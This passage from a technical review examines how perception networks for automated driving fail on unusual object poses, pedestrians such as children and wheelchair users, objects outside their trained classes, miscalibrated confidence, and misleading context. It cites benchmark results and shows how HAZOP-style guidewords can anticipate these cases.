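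Later networks did much better. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites an error rate of 14.5 per cent on random rotations for EfficientNet, the most robust of 37 networks in earlier work, though the set-up differed from Alcorn's. The paper then compares people with five other vision networks on 51 kinds of object, with two names to choose from for each picture. For rotated objects, people were right 98.9 per cent of the time and the best network 70.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Almost half of these pictures were chosen because EfficientNet had failed on them, which is unfair to networks. The best network still reached only 82 per cent on the rest, so this selection does not explain the whole gap.

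Human accuracy fell towards that of the networks when Ollikka and colleagues showed the pictures of unusual poses for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. A safety requirement based on what people recognise at a glance, as with the 200-millisecond limit in Hu and colleagues' tests of image damage, would therefore be too lenient for unusual poses.

### Detection rates by type of vehicle and pedestrian

The gaps are smaller in recordings from real streets than for the rendered buses, but they affect objects that cars encounter every day. Jiang and colleagues' detector had an average precision (mAP50 for a single class) of 0.90 on vehicles 3 to 7 metres long, which made up 96 per cent of all vehicles, and 0.60 on longer ones. The detector used lidar to locate vehicles in three dimensions, so these figures do not apply directly to cameras. A long lorry close to the car may also be harder to box precisely,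 regardless of training.

The oldest known gap in pedestrian detection is between children and adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 33 detection methods and found that they missed children about 1.3 times as often as adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors on four datasets. Children had a significantly higher miss rate in 30 of the 32 combinations, and the average difference was 20.14 per cent. Children are both smaller and less common in the images than adults, and neither paper separates the two effects.

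Pose also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and sorted the misses by pose. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight arms. Side views are the most worrying of these because someone crossing in front of the car appears side-on.

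Rarity explains only part of this pattern. About three quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, and the detectors still missed them more often than people with bent elbows. A bent elbow may make the outline more distinctive. Cascade R-CNN, which had the lowest miss rate, also had the smallest gaps, and its developers had pretrained it on several large and varied datasets. This is encouraging, but one detector is not enough to show that the variety of the data narrowed the gaps.

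The main driving datasets label wheelchair users as pedestrians without marking the wheelchair, according to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), so nobody can work out from those labels how often a detector misses wheelchair users. Liu and colleagues filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and trained seven detectors to tell nine categories apart. The detectors' mAP50 ranged from 55.6 to 73.9 per cent. Confusing a person who pushes a wheelchair with the person sitting in it also counts as an error, so these scores are not miss rates. The actors were graduate students in a car park, filmed from a four-metre pole. A car's camera would see real users from a lower angle.

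### Datasets of rare driving scenes

For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of its recorded driving for rare scenes. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. People then reviewed these and rejected 70 per cent, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the original mileage. The published dataset, which draws on the same method, has 4,021 short segments.

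In 6.39 million miles (10.3 million km) of driving, a variant that occurs once per 100,000 km would appear about 103 times. Even if a network detected every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 2.9 per cent. The 0.03 per cent figure covers all kinds of rare scene together. Most of the eleven categories concern traffic, such as cut-ins, roadworks and difficult junctions, and only a few concern what objects look like.

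The automatic filters also rely on labels from Waymo's own detection software, so they could miss an object that the software did not detect at all, perhaps because it looked so strange.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents a thousand scenarios recorded over two years, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates synthetic multi-camera recordings of rare events and reports separate simulation scores for work zones, cyclists, complex junctions and uncommon vehicles. These datasets and Waymo's score the car's path, and a good path does not prove that the network recognised the object. The car may have slowed down for another reason, or the object may not have been in the way.

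### What larger models change

Vision-language models learn from far more varied images than a driving dataset can hold, and there is some evidence that this helps. In Ollikka and colleagues' test, Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 97.7 per cent of the rotated objects, nearly as many as people did. The accuracy of the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time dropped considerably, so size and broad training did not guarantee good performance. It is unclear from the test why the models differed.

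Naming an object is also easier than telling which way it faces. Plummer (2026) reports in *Seeing Isn't Orienting* that 24 vision-language models, including some that do well on general spatial tests, did little better than chance on questions about object orientation. Such a model might recognize the towed car as a car but predict the wrong direction of travel.

Wagner and colleagues tested driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. In rare scenes, the best of these, Alpamayo 2, strayed 2.5 metres on average from the reference path, while the best conventional end-to-end network strayed 10 metres. The gap may not be due to the reasoning, because the models were also trained differently. The written reasoning and the planned path disagreed in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. For example, a model could write that a lorry is lying across the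 lane but plan to drive into it. The reasoning was usually better than the path.

The group takes this as support for its view that decisions, and no longer perception, are the bottleneck in rare situations. I<br>

t may be right about the scenes it collected, most of which are difficult because of what the driver has to do. But the experiments did not measure detection, so they leave open how often the models failed to recognise an odd-looking object in the first place.

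### What an analyst would think of and what needs data mining

Guidewords handle changes of geometry quite well. The table applies them to the parameters of an object:

| Variant | Guideword and parameter | What the analyst must add |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry on its side | More, orientation | The object and the angle |
| Car towed backwards | Reverse, orientation | That a car can move while facing the wrong way |
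| Child | Less, size | Almost nothing |
| Lorry cab without its trailer | Part of, shape | That cabs travel alone |
| Wheelchair user | As well as, shape | Who uses the road, and with what equipment |
| Person in a carnival costume | Other than, texture or shape | Local customs and their dates |
| Bicycle hidden by its cargo | In front of, position | What people carry on bicycles |
| Pedestrian with straight arms | None, because the pose is ordinary | Miss rates for each pose |

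An analyst would probably reach the first four by working through the combinations, but nothing about light or geometry leads to costume, cargo or custom. The guideword "other than" applied to texture covers a person dressed as a dinosaur, but it also covers countless other things, and only someone who knows about carnival will pick the costume. An analyst has no reason to write anything down for the straight arms.

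One of Jiang and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing a guideword. They started with labels for a tenth of the recordings, then added labels for 3 per cent of the remaining objects, chosen in different ways. Choosing the objects with the largest predicted boxes, much as the guideword "more size" would suggest, gave an average precision of 0.498 on long vehicles, compared with 0.355 for a random choice. It did not help with ordinary vehicles, where the score was slightly lower (0.871 compared with 0.881). Choosing the objects that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about gave only 0.341 on long vehicles, because it mostly selected hard objects.

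Their own method does not need a name for the variant. The detector describes each object by a list of numbers, x, and a second model estimates how densely the known objects fill the space around x. The rareness score is

r = −log p(x)

where p(x) is that density. An object with few neighbours gets a high score, whatever makes it unusual. Long vehicles made up 30.6 per cent of the objects selected this way, although nobody had told the model to look for length. Among the rarest objects in the whole dataset were a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a truck's loading ramp, protruding ducts and some boxes that annotators had simply drawn wrongly. Few analysts would have listed the ducts.

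Data mining also misses some rare cases. The method scores only objects that the detector has already found, so it misses an overturned lorry that produces no box. It also cannot find anything the cars have never encountered, whereas an analyst can write down "lorry on its side" before the first one appears. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, built a tool for simulating scenes that an analyst has imagined. The designer still has to think of the rare scene and the objects in it, then describes it in a fixed vocabulary of vehicles, people, actions and weather. The designer can also import any 3D object, and the software turns the description into a simulation.

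Waymo's group used Gemini to search its recordings for particular rare objects, but someone has to specify what to look for in such a search. The variants listed in a guideword session would serve well as queries, and strange objects found in the data could be added to the list.

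## Objects outside the trained classes and confident errors

Training on more pictures of overturned lorries can help a network recognise the next one, but if its only labels are car, truck and pedestrian, no number of pictures will let it label a cow correctly. The network then needs to flag the cow as an object it does not recognise.

### Fixed label sets

With three labels, the highest softmax probability never falls below 1/3. A system can refuse to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.7. This works for the cow only if the network gives it a low confidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to do that, because the penalty depends only on images that have one of the three labels.

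Object detectors can also miss an object outside their trained classes. Many score each label separately and draw no box if all the scores are low. Training can encourage this because regions without a labelled box normally count as background. If the training images contain unlabelled cows, the network is penalised for drawing boxes around them. A missing box may well be more dangerous than a wrong label, since a car would probably brake for a cow that its network had labelled "pedestrian".

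In segmentation, the network gives the cow's pixels one of its known labels. WildDash, for instance, has 28 labels and none for animals. Zendel and colleagues found that other benchmarks, such as Cityscapes, commonly don't score regions that annotators marked as unknown or invalid. A network can therefore label an unknown object as road without losing points.

### Wrong answers, high confidence and missing novelty signals

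Suppose the three-label network labels the cow a truck. At a confidence of 0.4, the threshold of 0.7 blocks the label, but at 0.98 the label passes and the planning software treats the cow as a truck.

Failing to signal that an object is novel is a separate fault, because low confidence has other causes. A vehicle half hidden in fog might get 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "truck" even though it is certainly one of the two. Softmax probabilities alone cannot distinguish this case from an object outside the trained classes.

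Some newer networks output a second quantity for this purpose. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested two of them, U3HS and Prior2Former. For every pixel, such a network produces a positive number κ for each of the K labels, which one can read as an amount of evidence. The probability of a label is its share of the total evidence, and the uncertainty is

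u = K / Σₖ κₖ

With three labels, the values (1, 1, 1) and (20, 20, 20) both give every label a probability of 1/3. But u is 1 in the first case, which has hardly any evidence, and 0.05 in the second, which has plenty of conflicting evidence.

A reliable signal would be very useful in a car. Willers and colleagues point out that the system could respond to it by giving more weight to other sensors, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing control to the driver.

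### Confidence far from the training data

Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the step that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident along almost any straight line away from the origin. The proof follows an input x as a growing number α multiplies it:

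1. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and non-zero, the network is a linear function plus constants, and the score of label k is vₖ · x + aₖ.
2. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region therefore never returns, and after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good.
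3. In that last region, the score of label j exceeds that of label k by α(vⱼ − vₖ) · x + (aⱼ − aₖ). Unless two labels tie exactly, the lead of the top label grows without limit, and softmax pushes its probability towards 1.

For two labels with scores 2a and a, softmax gives the first a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). This is 0.73 at a = 1 and 0.993 at a = 5. Dividing both scores by 5 before applying softmax would only raise the value of a at which the probability reaches 0.993, from 5 to 25.

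Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose scores are weighted sums of terms e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to a training example. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, so the scores do too, and each of K labels gets a probability close to 1/K.

The theorem does not by itself explain confident errors on camera images, because pixel values are bounded. Multiplying them by α is roughly like lengthening a photograph's exposure, which soon saturates the sensor. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats it. The effect can still occur on valid images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9 per cent confident, which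 took a median factor of 8.1. In a similar test, they clipped the scaled values to the permitted range, and the network gave 99.9 per cent of those images a confidence above 0.95.

Their measurements on ordinary pictures matter more for driving. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. They trained a second on CIFAR-10 and noise images, requiring it to give all ten labels equal probability on the noise, even after an adversary had altered the noise to raise the network's confidence. The table gives the average confidence of both networks and the share of unfamiliar images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images.

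| Images shown | Confidence, usual training | Share accepted | Confidence, noise added | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 95% | 0.948 | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 78.3% | 0.263 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of object) | 0.764 | 71.5% | 0.764 | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 66.7% | 0.745 | 67.7% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 81.8% | 0.100 | 0% |

The usual network was somewhat less confident about unfamiliar images, but not by enough for a confidence threshold to detect most of them. Adding noise to the training solved the problem for noise and largely solved it for house numbers, but changed nothing for CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues found that confidence was harder to lower when unfamiliar images were structurally similar to the training images. A cow on a motorway is surely closer to the CIFAR-100 case than to noise, because the surrounding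 road, sky and light are familiar.

### Calibration, then and now

Confidence can also mislead on images of known classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted a network's answers into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers n in a bin out of N in total:

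ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a network gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 300 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 180 are right. The first group makes up 0.25 of the answers, and its accuracy is 0.1 below its confidence. The second group's accuracy equals its confidence, so it adds no error. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025.

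On CIFAR-100, a ResNet with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 per cent, while LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had 4.9 per cent. The ResNet was more accurate but badly overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the penalty, −log p, by raising the network's confidence on those images, and that this higher confidence carries over to new images, which the network classifies correctly less often.

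Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number T before softmax, with T chosen on held-out images. This leaves the winning label unchanged, and it reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.3 per cent. The method assumes that the held-out images and later ones come from the same distribution.

Neural networks are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found better calibration in newer designs such as vision transformers. Hekler and colleagues then tested three more recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found that they tend to be underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8 per cent correctly,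 with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose. Distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in all these networks, which partly cancels the existing error in an underconfident network. If temperature scaling has already removed the underconfidence, the shift makes the network overconfident. At the two strongest levels of artificial image damage, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

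Vision-language models can also state their confidence as part of a written answer. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most of the models tuned to follow instructions or to reason in text had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 in most settings, and their stated confidence was systematically too high. Models built to reason about images were better calibrated. The questions included visual mathematics problems, so the figures may not apply to road scenes.

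Good calibration would not rule out confident errors on objects outside the trained classes, such as the cow. The shifted images in Hekler and colleagues' ImageNet tests all show ImageNet classes, so the tests do not cover unknown objects. Even if a test of 10,000 images included ten unknown objects and the network labelled each with a confidence of 0.95, those ten wrong answers would add less than 0.001 to the expected calibration error (ECE).

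### Finding unknown objects on the road

Researchers therefore test the detection of unknown objects directly. They usually give every pixel an anomaly score and rank the pixels by it. Average precision (AP) is high if the pixels of unknown objects rank first. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to flag 95 per cent of the pixels of unknown objects.

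The Lost and Found dataset shows small unexpected obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo. Schmidt and colleagues report an AP of 66.6 per cent and an FPR95 of 16.8 per cent for Prior2Former. For U3HS, they report 55.8 and 26.1 per cent, with the FPR95 rising above 40 per cent in synthetic fog. Neither network needs examples of unknown objects in training. An FPR95 of 16.8 per cent is too high for a car to act on every alarm. In a scene with 1,000 unknown pixels and 100,000 ordinary ones, a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the unknown pixels would flag 950 of them, along with 16,800 ordinary pixels.

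SegmentMeIfYouCan has separate image sets for unknown objects in general and for obstacles on the road, and it scores the detection of whole objects as well as pixels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 69.8 on the obstacle images for an earlier method, Mask2Anomaly. F1 combines the share of obstacles found with the share of alarms that are real, so a method with about 70 per cent on both would get about the same score. The paper's own method, VL-Anomaly, does slightly better overall. In the pixel ranking, it beats Mask2Anomaly by 6.4 points on the images of unknown objects in general.

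These scores also depend on a method's training data. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts methods by whether they retrain the segmentation network, train an extra network or use outlier exposure, which means training the network on examples of outliers. A method that uses outlier exposure may score well partly because its training outliers resemble the test objects, and an engineer can't count on the same resemblance in the objects a vehicle encounters in use.

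Adding a laser scanner does not remove the difficulty. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) used camera images to refine the anomaly scores of laser points. On the validation set of Spotting the Unexpected, a dataset of unexpected road objects, this raised AP from 27.5 to 35.7 per cent and cut FPR95 from 34.9 to 10.6 per cent. Catching 95 per cent of the anomalous points still meant screening 20.6 million points, down from 67.5 million.

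### Tests in which the right answer is a refusal

In an ordinary benchmark, a network gains nothing by admitting failure. A guess might be right, while a refusal never scores. Zendel and colleagues therefore added negative tests to WildDash, images outside the task on which a good system should mark its output as invalid. The 2018 benchmark has 15 of them:

- Five are altered road scenes, including one upside down, one with inverted colours and one cut up and rearranged.
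- Five show noise or next to nothing, such as a white wall or a black frame with an error message.
- Five are real pictures of something else: clouds, an anthill, an indoor group photo, an aquarium and a road scene made of toys.

A pixel counts as correct if the network either marks it invalid or gives it a label that applies, because an upside-down street still contains a road and cars.

The network trained on Cityscapes scored an mIoU of 7.2 per cent on these images. The one trained on a similar number of Mapillary images scored 12.9, and the one trained on about six times as many scored 27.4. On the ordinary WildDash images, the larger Mapillary set raised the score by only about two points. More data may help more outside the task than within it, although 15 images are a very small sample. The scores don't prove that any network rejected anything. The group trained all three only on labels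 that the benchmark evaluates, so most of their points probably came from legitimate labels.

*Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) reports that WildDash 2 still counts both kinds of answer as correct. The paper's own network lost points because it found more ordinary content in the negative images than its competitors did. According to *Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* (2024), the overall score weights negative and ordinary images by how often they occur in the benchmark. *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts* (2022) lists a network called MSeg at 38.7 per cent on ordinary images, 24.7 on negative ones and 35.2 overall, which implies that the negative images carry about a quarter of the weight, enough for a developer who ignored them to lose places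 in the ranking.

Engineers have found two ways to improve results on these tests. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019) pasted ImageNet pictures into road scenes and trained networks to recognise them as outliers. Its two networks beat all earlier entries by a wide margin on negative images and also reached the highest mIoU on ordinary ones, so the outlier training did not obviously reduce accuracy there. *Automated Label Unification* combined the labels of several datasets into one large set. Predicting any label that WildDash 2 does not evaluate then counts as a refusal. The network can refuse more objects because it has labels for more of them, but the same problem remains for objects outside the larger set.

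### Guidewords and the label set

An analyst using the CV-HAZOP guidewords could have come up with many of WildDash's negative images. "Reverse" applied to the camera's orientation gives the upside-down street, "other than" applied to its colour response gives the inverted colours, and "no" applied to its signal gives a black frame. The aquarium image is much harder to think of this way, because "where else" applied to the camera's position covers every other location as well.

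The object guidewords can point analysts to unknown objects on the road. "As well as" suggests an additional object in the lane, and "other than" suggests a different one from what the driver expects. But whether a cow is unknown to the network depends on the classes it was trained on, not on any parameter of the light, the air, the object or the camera. If engineers add the label "animal" and retrain the network on pictures of cows, the cow becomes a known class while its image stays the same. Which class an object belongs to also depends on labelling decisions. WildDash's rules put tractors under "truck" and motor rickshaws under "motorcycle", unless the rickshaw's main purpose is transport, in which case it is also labelled "truck".

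The label set, unlike the appearance of trucks, is written down. This makes it a specification in the sense that a coolant flow is, so an analyst can apply guidewords to it directly. "Part of" prompts a search for objects in the area of use that have no label. "Other than" picks out objects that share a label only by convention, such as the rickshaw, and "as well as" picks out those that fit two labels. Each answer leads to a test with a clear criterion, such as whether the system signals novelty, or at least draws a box, when a cow stands in the lane.

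No list of objects outside the trained classes will ever be complete, and success on some unknown objects is weak evidence of success on others. Hein and colleagues' second network rejected every noise image at its threshold but still accepted 71 per cent of the CIFAR-100 pictures. A useful negative test set for driving would therefore consist mostly of unknown objects in ordinary road scenes, with few noise images or pictures unrelated to driving.

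## Errors caused by surroundings and context

A network with a "cow" label can still miss a cow in plain view. Beery, Van Horn and Perona show in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) that a commercial image-labelling service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an alpine pasture. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

A context error is a wrong output that depends on an object's surroundings, although the object itself is ordinary and clearly visible. Context errors take three forms:

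- **Misplaced object.** The network misses or mislabels a known object in an unusual place, such as a fallen tree on the street, which Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, call a contextual anomaly.
- **Disturbing object.** The presence of one object changes what the network detects elsewhere in the image.
- **Depiction or lookalike.** The network takes a person on a billboard for a pedestrian, or the moon for an amber light. A traffic light carried on a lorry is a related case, since the light is real but doesn't control any traffic.

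A network can fail by giving an object's surroundings too much weight or too little. A cow is a cow on any background, so changing the background should not change the network's answer. But the network needs the surroundings to tell a real object from a picture of one. The same pixels show a pedestrian if they are above a pavement, and a poster if they are inside an advertising frame.

### Familiar animals at new locations

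Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes such as coyote and bird. They trained networks on images from ten locations, then tested them on images taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region with largely the same species.

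An Inception-v3 classifier mislabelled 19.1 per cent of the animal images at familiar locations and 41.0 per cent at new ones. With the images cropped to the animal, the error rates were 8.1 and 19.6 per cent. Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the background can't explain the whole gap. Lighting, camera model and viewing angle also differed between locations. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same data to test transfer between regions, lists poor illumination, motion blur and hidden animals among the difficulties of the data. The experiment is good evidence that performance depends on location, but it doesn't separate the effects of context from those of optical hazards.

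Training on all the images from each location instead of half of them raised accuracy at new locations by only 0.4 percentage points.

Detection accuracy fell less at new locations than classification accuracy did. Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, scored about 77 per cent mAP at familiar locations and 71 at new ones. Taking the most confident detection from each short burst of frames raised both scores to about 85. A follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019), therefore proposed finding animals with a general detector and training only the classifier on a small set of labelled images for each new region.

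### Objects pasted into scenes

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested the effect of surroundings by cutting objects out of photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled classes, and pasting them into other COCO photographs at many positions. The detector missed an elephant pasted into a living room at some positions and labelled it a "chair" at another. Adding the elephant also caused the detector to miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and to change a chair's label to "couch".

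For 29 images, the group measured how much each pasted object changed the other detections. They matched boxes of the same class before and after pasting and computed

S = (sum of the overlaps of matched boxes) / max(n′ − 1, n)

where n is the number of boxes before pasting and n′ the number after, with one subtracted for the pasted object. If a scene has four boxes, and three stay exactly the same while one vanishes, S is 0.75. The table shows how often S fell below two thresholds.

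| Positions counted | S below 0.5 | S below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the large changes occurred because the pasted object hid part of something else, which is a visibility problem. The 4.5 per cent in the bottom row is the cleaner estimate of the effect of context, but it comes from few images, and the unnatural-looking edges of the cut-outs may have contributed to it. Errors also appeared when the group copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so unfamiliar combinations of objects were not the only cause.

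Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that feature interference is the main cause of these errors. A detector describes an object using features from a rectangular box, which includes some background, and each feature also depends on pixels outside the box. In one image, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the box did not change the label, but blanking the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

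The effect can spread further in a later processing step, where detectors usually suppress any box that overlaps a more confident one. If the pasted object hides object A, a box for object B that A's box had suppressed may reappear and suppress another. This chain can reach objects far from the pasted one.

### Detectors and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors also depend on context. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five, including YOLO26 and the transformer-based RF-DETR. They took COCO photographs with a single object and replaced the background with a natural scene. The detectors then missed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many objects. False alarms fell by 33 to 61 per cent, probably in part because the researchers had chosen backgrounds without detectable objects.

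They also measured how well each object fitted its new scene, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(o, s) = log[P(o, s) / (P(o) P(s))] / (−log P(o, s))

P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(s) is the share that show scene s, and P(o, s) is the share with both. If the object and the scene each occur in 10 per cent of images and occur together in 1 per cent, the rate expected by chance, NPMI is 0. If they occur together in 5 per cent, it is 0.54. NPMI is 0.87 for a pizza in a pizzeria and −0.18 for a pizza in a Zen garden.

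In the fifth of scenes where the surroundings suited the objects least, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5 per cent. Where such a box remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3 per cent on average. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers only some of the missed objects, because many have no well-placed box to accept.

The pattern also appeared in 36,335 object–scene pairs from unedited photographs, so pasting objects into scenes did not create it. The detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least fitting scenes than in the middle group, but they also missed 8 to 23 per cent more in the most fitting scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn to recognise only a narrow range of appearances for an object in its usual place. The comparison of unedited photographs does not rule out another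 explanation, that typical scenes are more crowded.

Vision-language models can miss objects that are unexpected in a scene and report expected objects that are absent. In *ORIC* (2025), Li, Ling and colleagues asked four models 50 questions about whether an object was present in an image, then kept the images but changed the object in each question. For a baseball field, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle", which was also present but less expected. The models' F1 scores dropped from 96–100 to 58–61, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

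The group attributes the drop purely to context because the images were identical. But the new question is about a different object, which may be smaller or less visible. A larger comparison partly addresses this by grouping objects by size. GPT-5, released in August 2025, found 94 per cent of large objects in an ordinary benchmark and 84 per cent in ORIC's. For small objects, the figures were 78 and 68 per cent.

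On the full set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 recognised 71 per cent of the unexpected objects that were present and correctly rejected 89 per cent of the plausible ones that were absent. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro recognised 92 per cent but rejected only 55 per cent. GPT-5 had also helped to choose the objects that were present, by picking those it classed as unexpected given a list of the others. This may have made the test harder for it, but the best of the 18 models, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored only about one point higher than GPT-5 overall.

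### Why context also helps

Using the surroundings is reasonable when the object itself gives little evidence. Suppose a small, blurred patch is three times as likely to look the way it does if it shows a car as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is a car are three times the odds before looking at the patch:

| Scene | Chance of a car before looking | After a blurred patch (3 times as likely) | After a sharp patch (10,000 times as likely) |
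|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.5 | 0.75 | Above 0.999 |
| Living room | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

A system that uses context correctly relies on the scene to identify a blurred patch but hardly needs it for a sharp one. It will still miss some blurred cars in strange places, but it should not miss clear ones. When a detector misses a large, sharp object because of its background, it is giving the background too much weight.

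There is evidence that context improves detection in practice. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of more than 265 publications, concludes that context can improve detectors where an object is hard to recognise in isolation. The review's scope includes small and camouflaged objects. *Don't let the information slip away* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many detectors neglect the background, and reports state-of-the-art results on COCO for a design meant to use it. Those results are for the whole design, so they do not show how much the background contributed.

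Removing the background tests this more directly. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced it with a single colour, the detectors missed 13 per cent more objects on average, with results ranging from 3 per cent fewer to 43 per cent more. In the camera-trap experiment, cropping more than halved the classifier's error rate, but it also made the animals larger in the network's input, so the gain may not come from removing the background.

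Training results suggest that current detectors rely on context more than they should. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 extra images in which they had swapped the background or moved, resized or rotated an object. Depending on the mixture of training images, the detector missed 9 to 21 per cent fewer objects, even on ordinary photographs. If its original reliance on context had been optimal for ordinary photographs, breaking the link between objects and their usual context in training should have made it perform worse on them.

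### Reflected and printed pedestrians

To tell a depiction of a person from a real person, a network has to use more of the surroundings. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, labelled people in more than 47,000 street images from 31 European cities. They put large posters of people and reflections of people in shop windows into one separate class, and counted a detector's "pedestrian" boxes on either as errors.

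Depictions, such as posters, and reflections were among the main sources of false alarms for the group's best detector, a version of Faster R-CNN. Raising the confidence threshold reduced the total number of false alarms but increased the share due to these two causes. A stricter threshold removes other mistakes first because the network often assigns high confidence to depictions and reflections. The results do not separate the two, so it is unclear which is harder for the detector.

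A pedestrian reflected in a shop window and one printed on a poster can produce the same pixels, so a single frame may not be enough to tell them apart. In terms of the rendering equation, the reflected figure comes from the incoming light L′, which has already bounced off a real person. The printed figure is in the reflectance r, because the ink makes the paper reflect differently from point to point.

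Several views of a scene can distinguish a person's reflection in a window from a person printed on a poster. The reflection in a flat window appears as far behind the glass as the real person is in front of it, and it moves when the person does. The printed figure stays on the surface of the poster. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) recommends checking whether a supposed pedestrian stands on the ground and tracking it from frame to frame, since a reflection may vanish in the next frame. Tracking helps less with a poster, which stays where it is, and a life-size poster at street level may also pass the ground check.

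A pedestrian's reflection is an optical problem because the path of the light makes a person appear where nobody is standing. With a printed pedestrian, the light and camera can both behave normally, and the error is one of meaning because the network treats a picture of a person as a person. The network may output the same "pedestrian" box with the same confidence in both cases.

Engineers still have good reason to distinguish reflections of people from posters of people, because only a reflection shows a real person nearby. That person may be about to step into the road from a spot the camera can't see, so discarding every reflection would also discard some useful warnings.

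### Which context errors the guidewords reach

Several CV-HAZOP guidewords describe relations between things, which makes them better suited to context than to invisible patterns in pixels:

| Context error | Guideword and property | What the analyst must add |
|---|---|---|
| Car parked on the pavement | Where else, object position | Which places are unusual in the training images |
| Extra object that makes another disappear from the output | As well as, object position | Which object, where, and what it will affect |
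| Cat labelled "zebra" behind another object | In front of, object position | Which label the covering object suggests |
| Pedestrian in a shop window | More, reflectance | Almost nothing |
| Pedestrian on a poster | Other than, object texture | That the network may take a picture for a person |
| Traffic light on a lorry | Where else, object position | That the light has no authority there |
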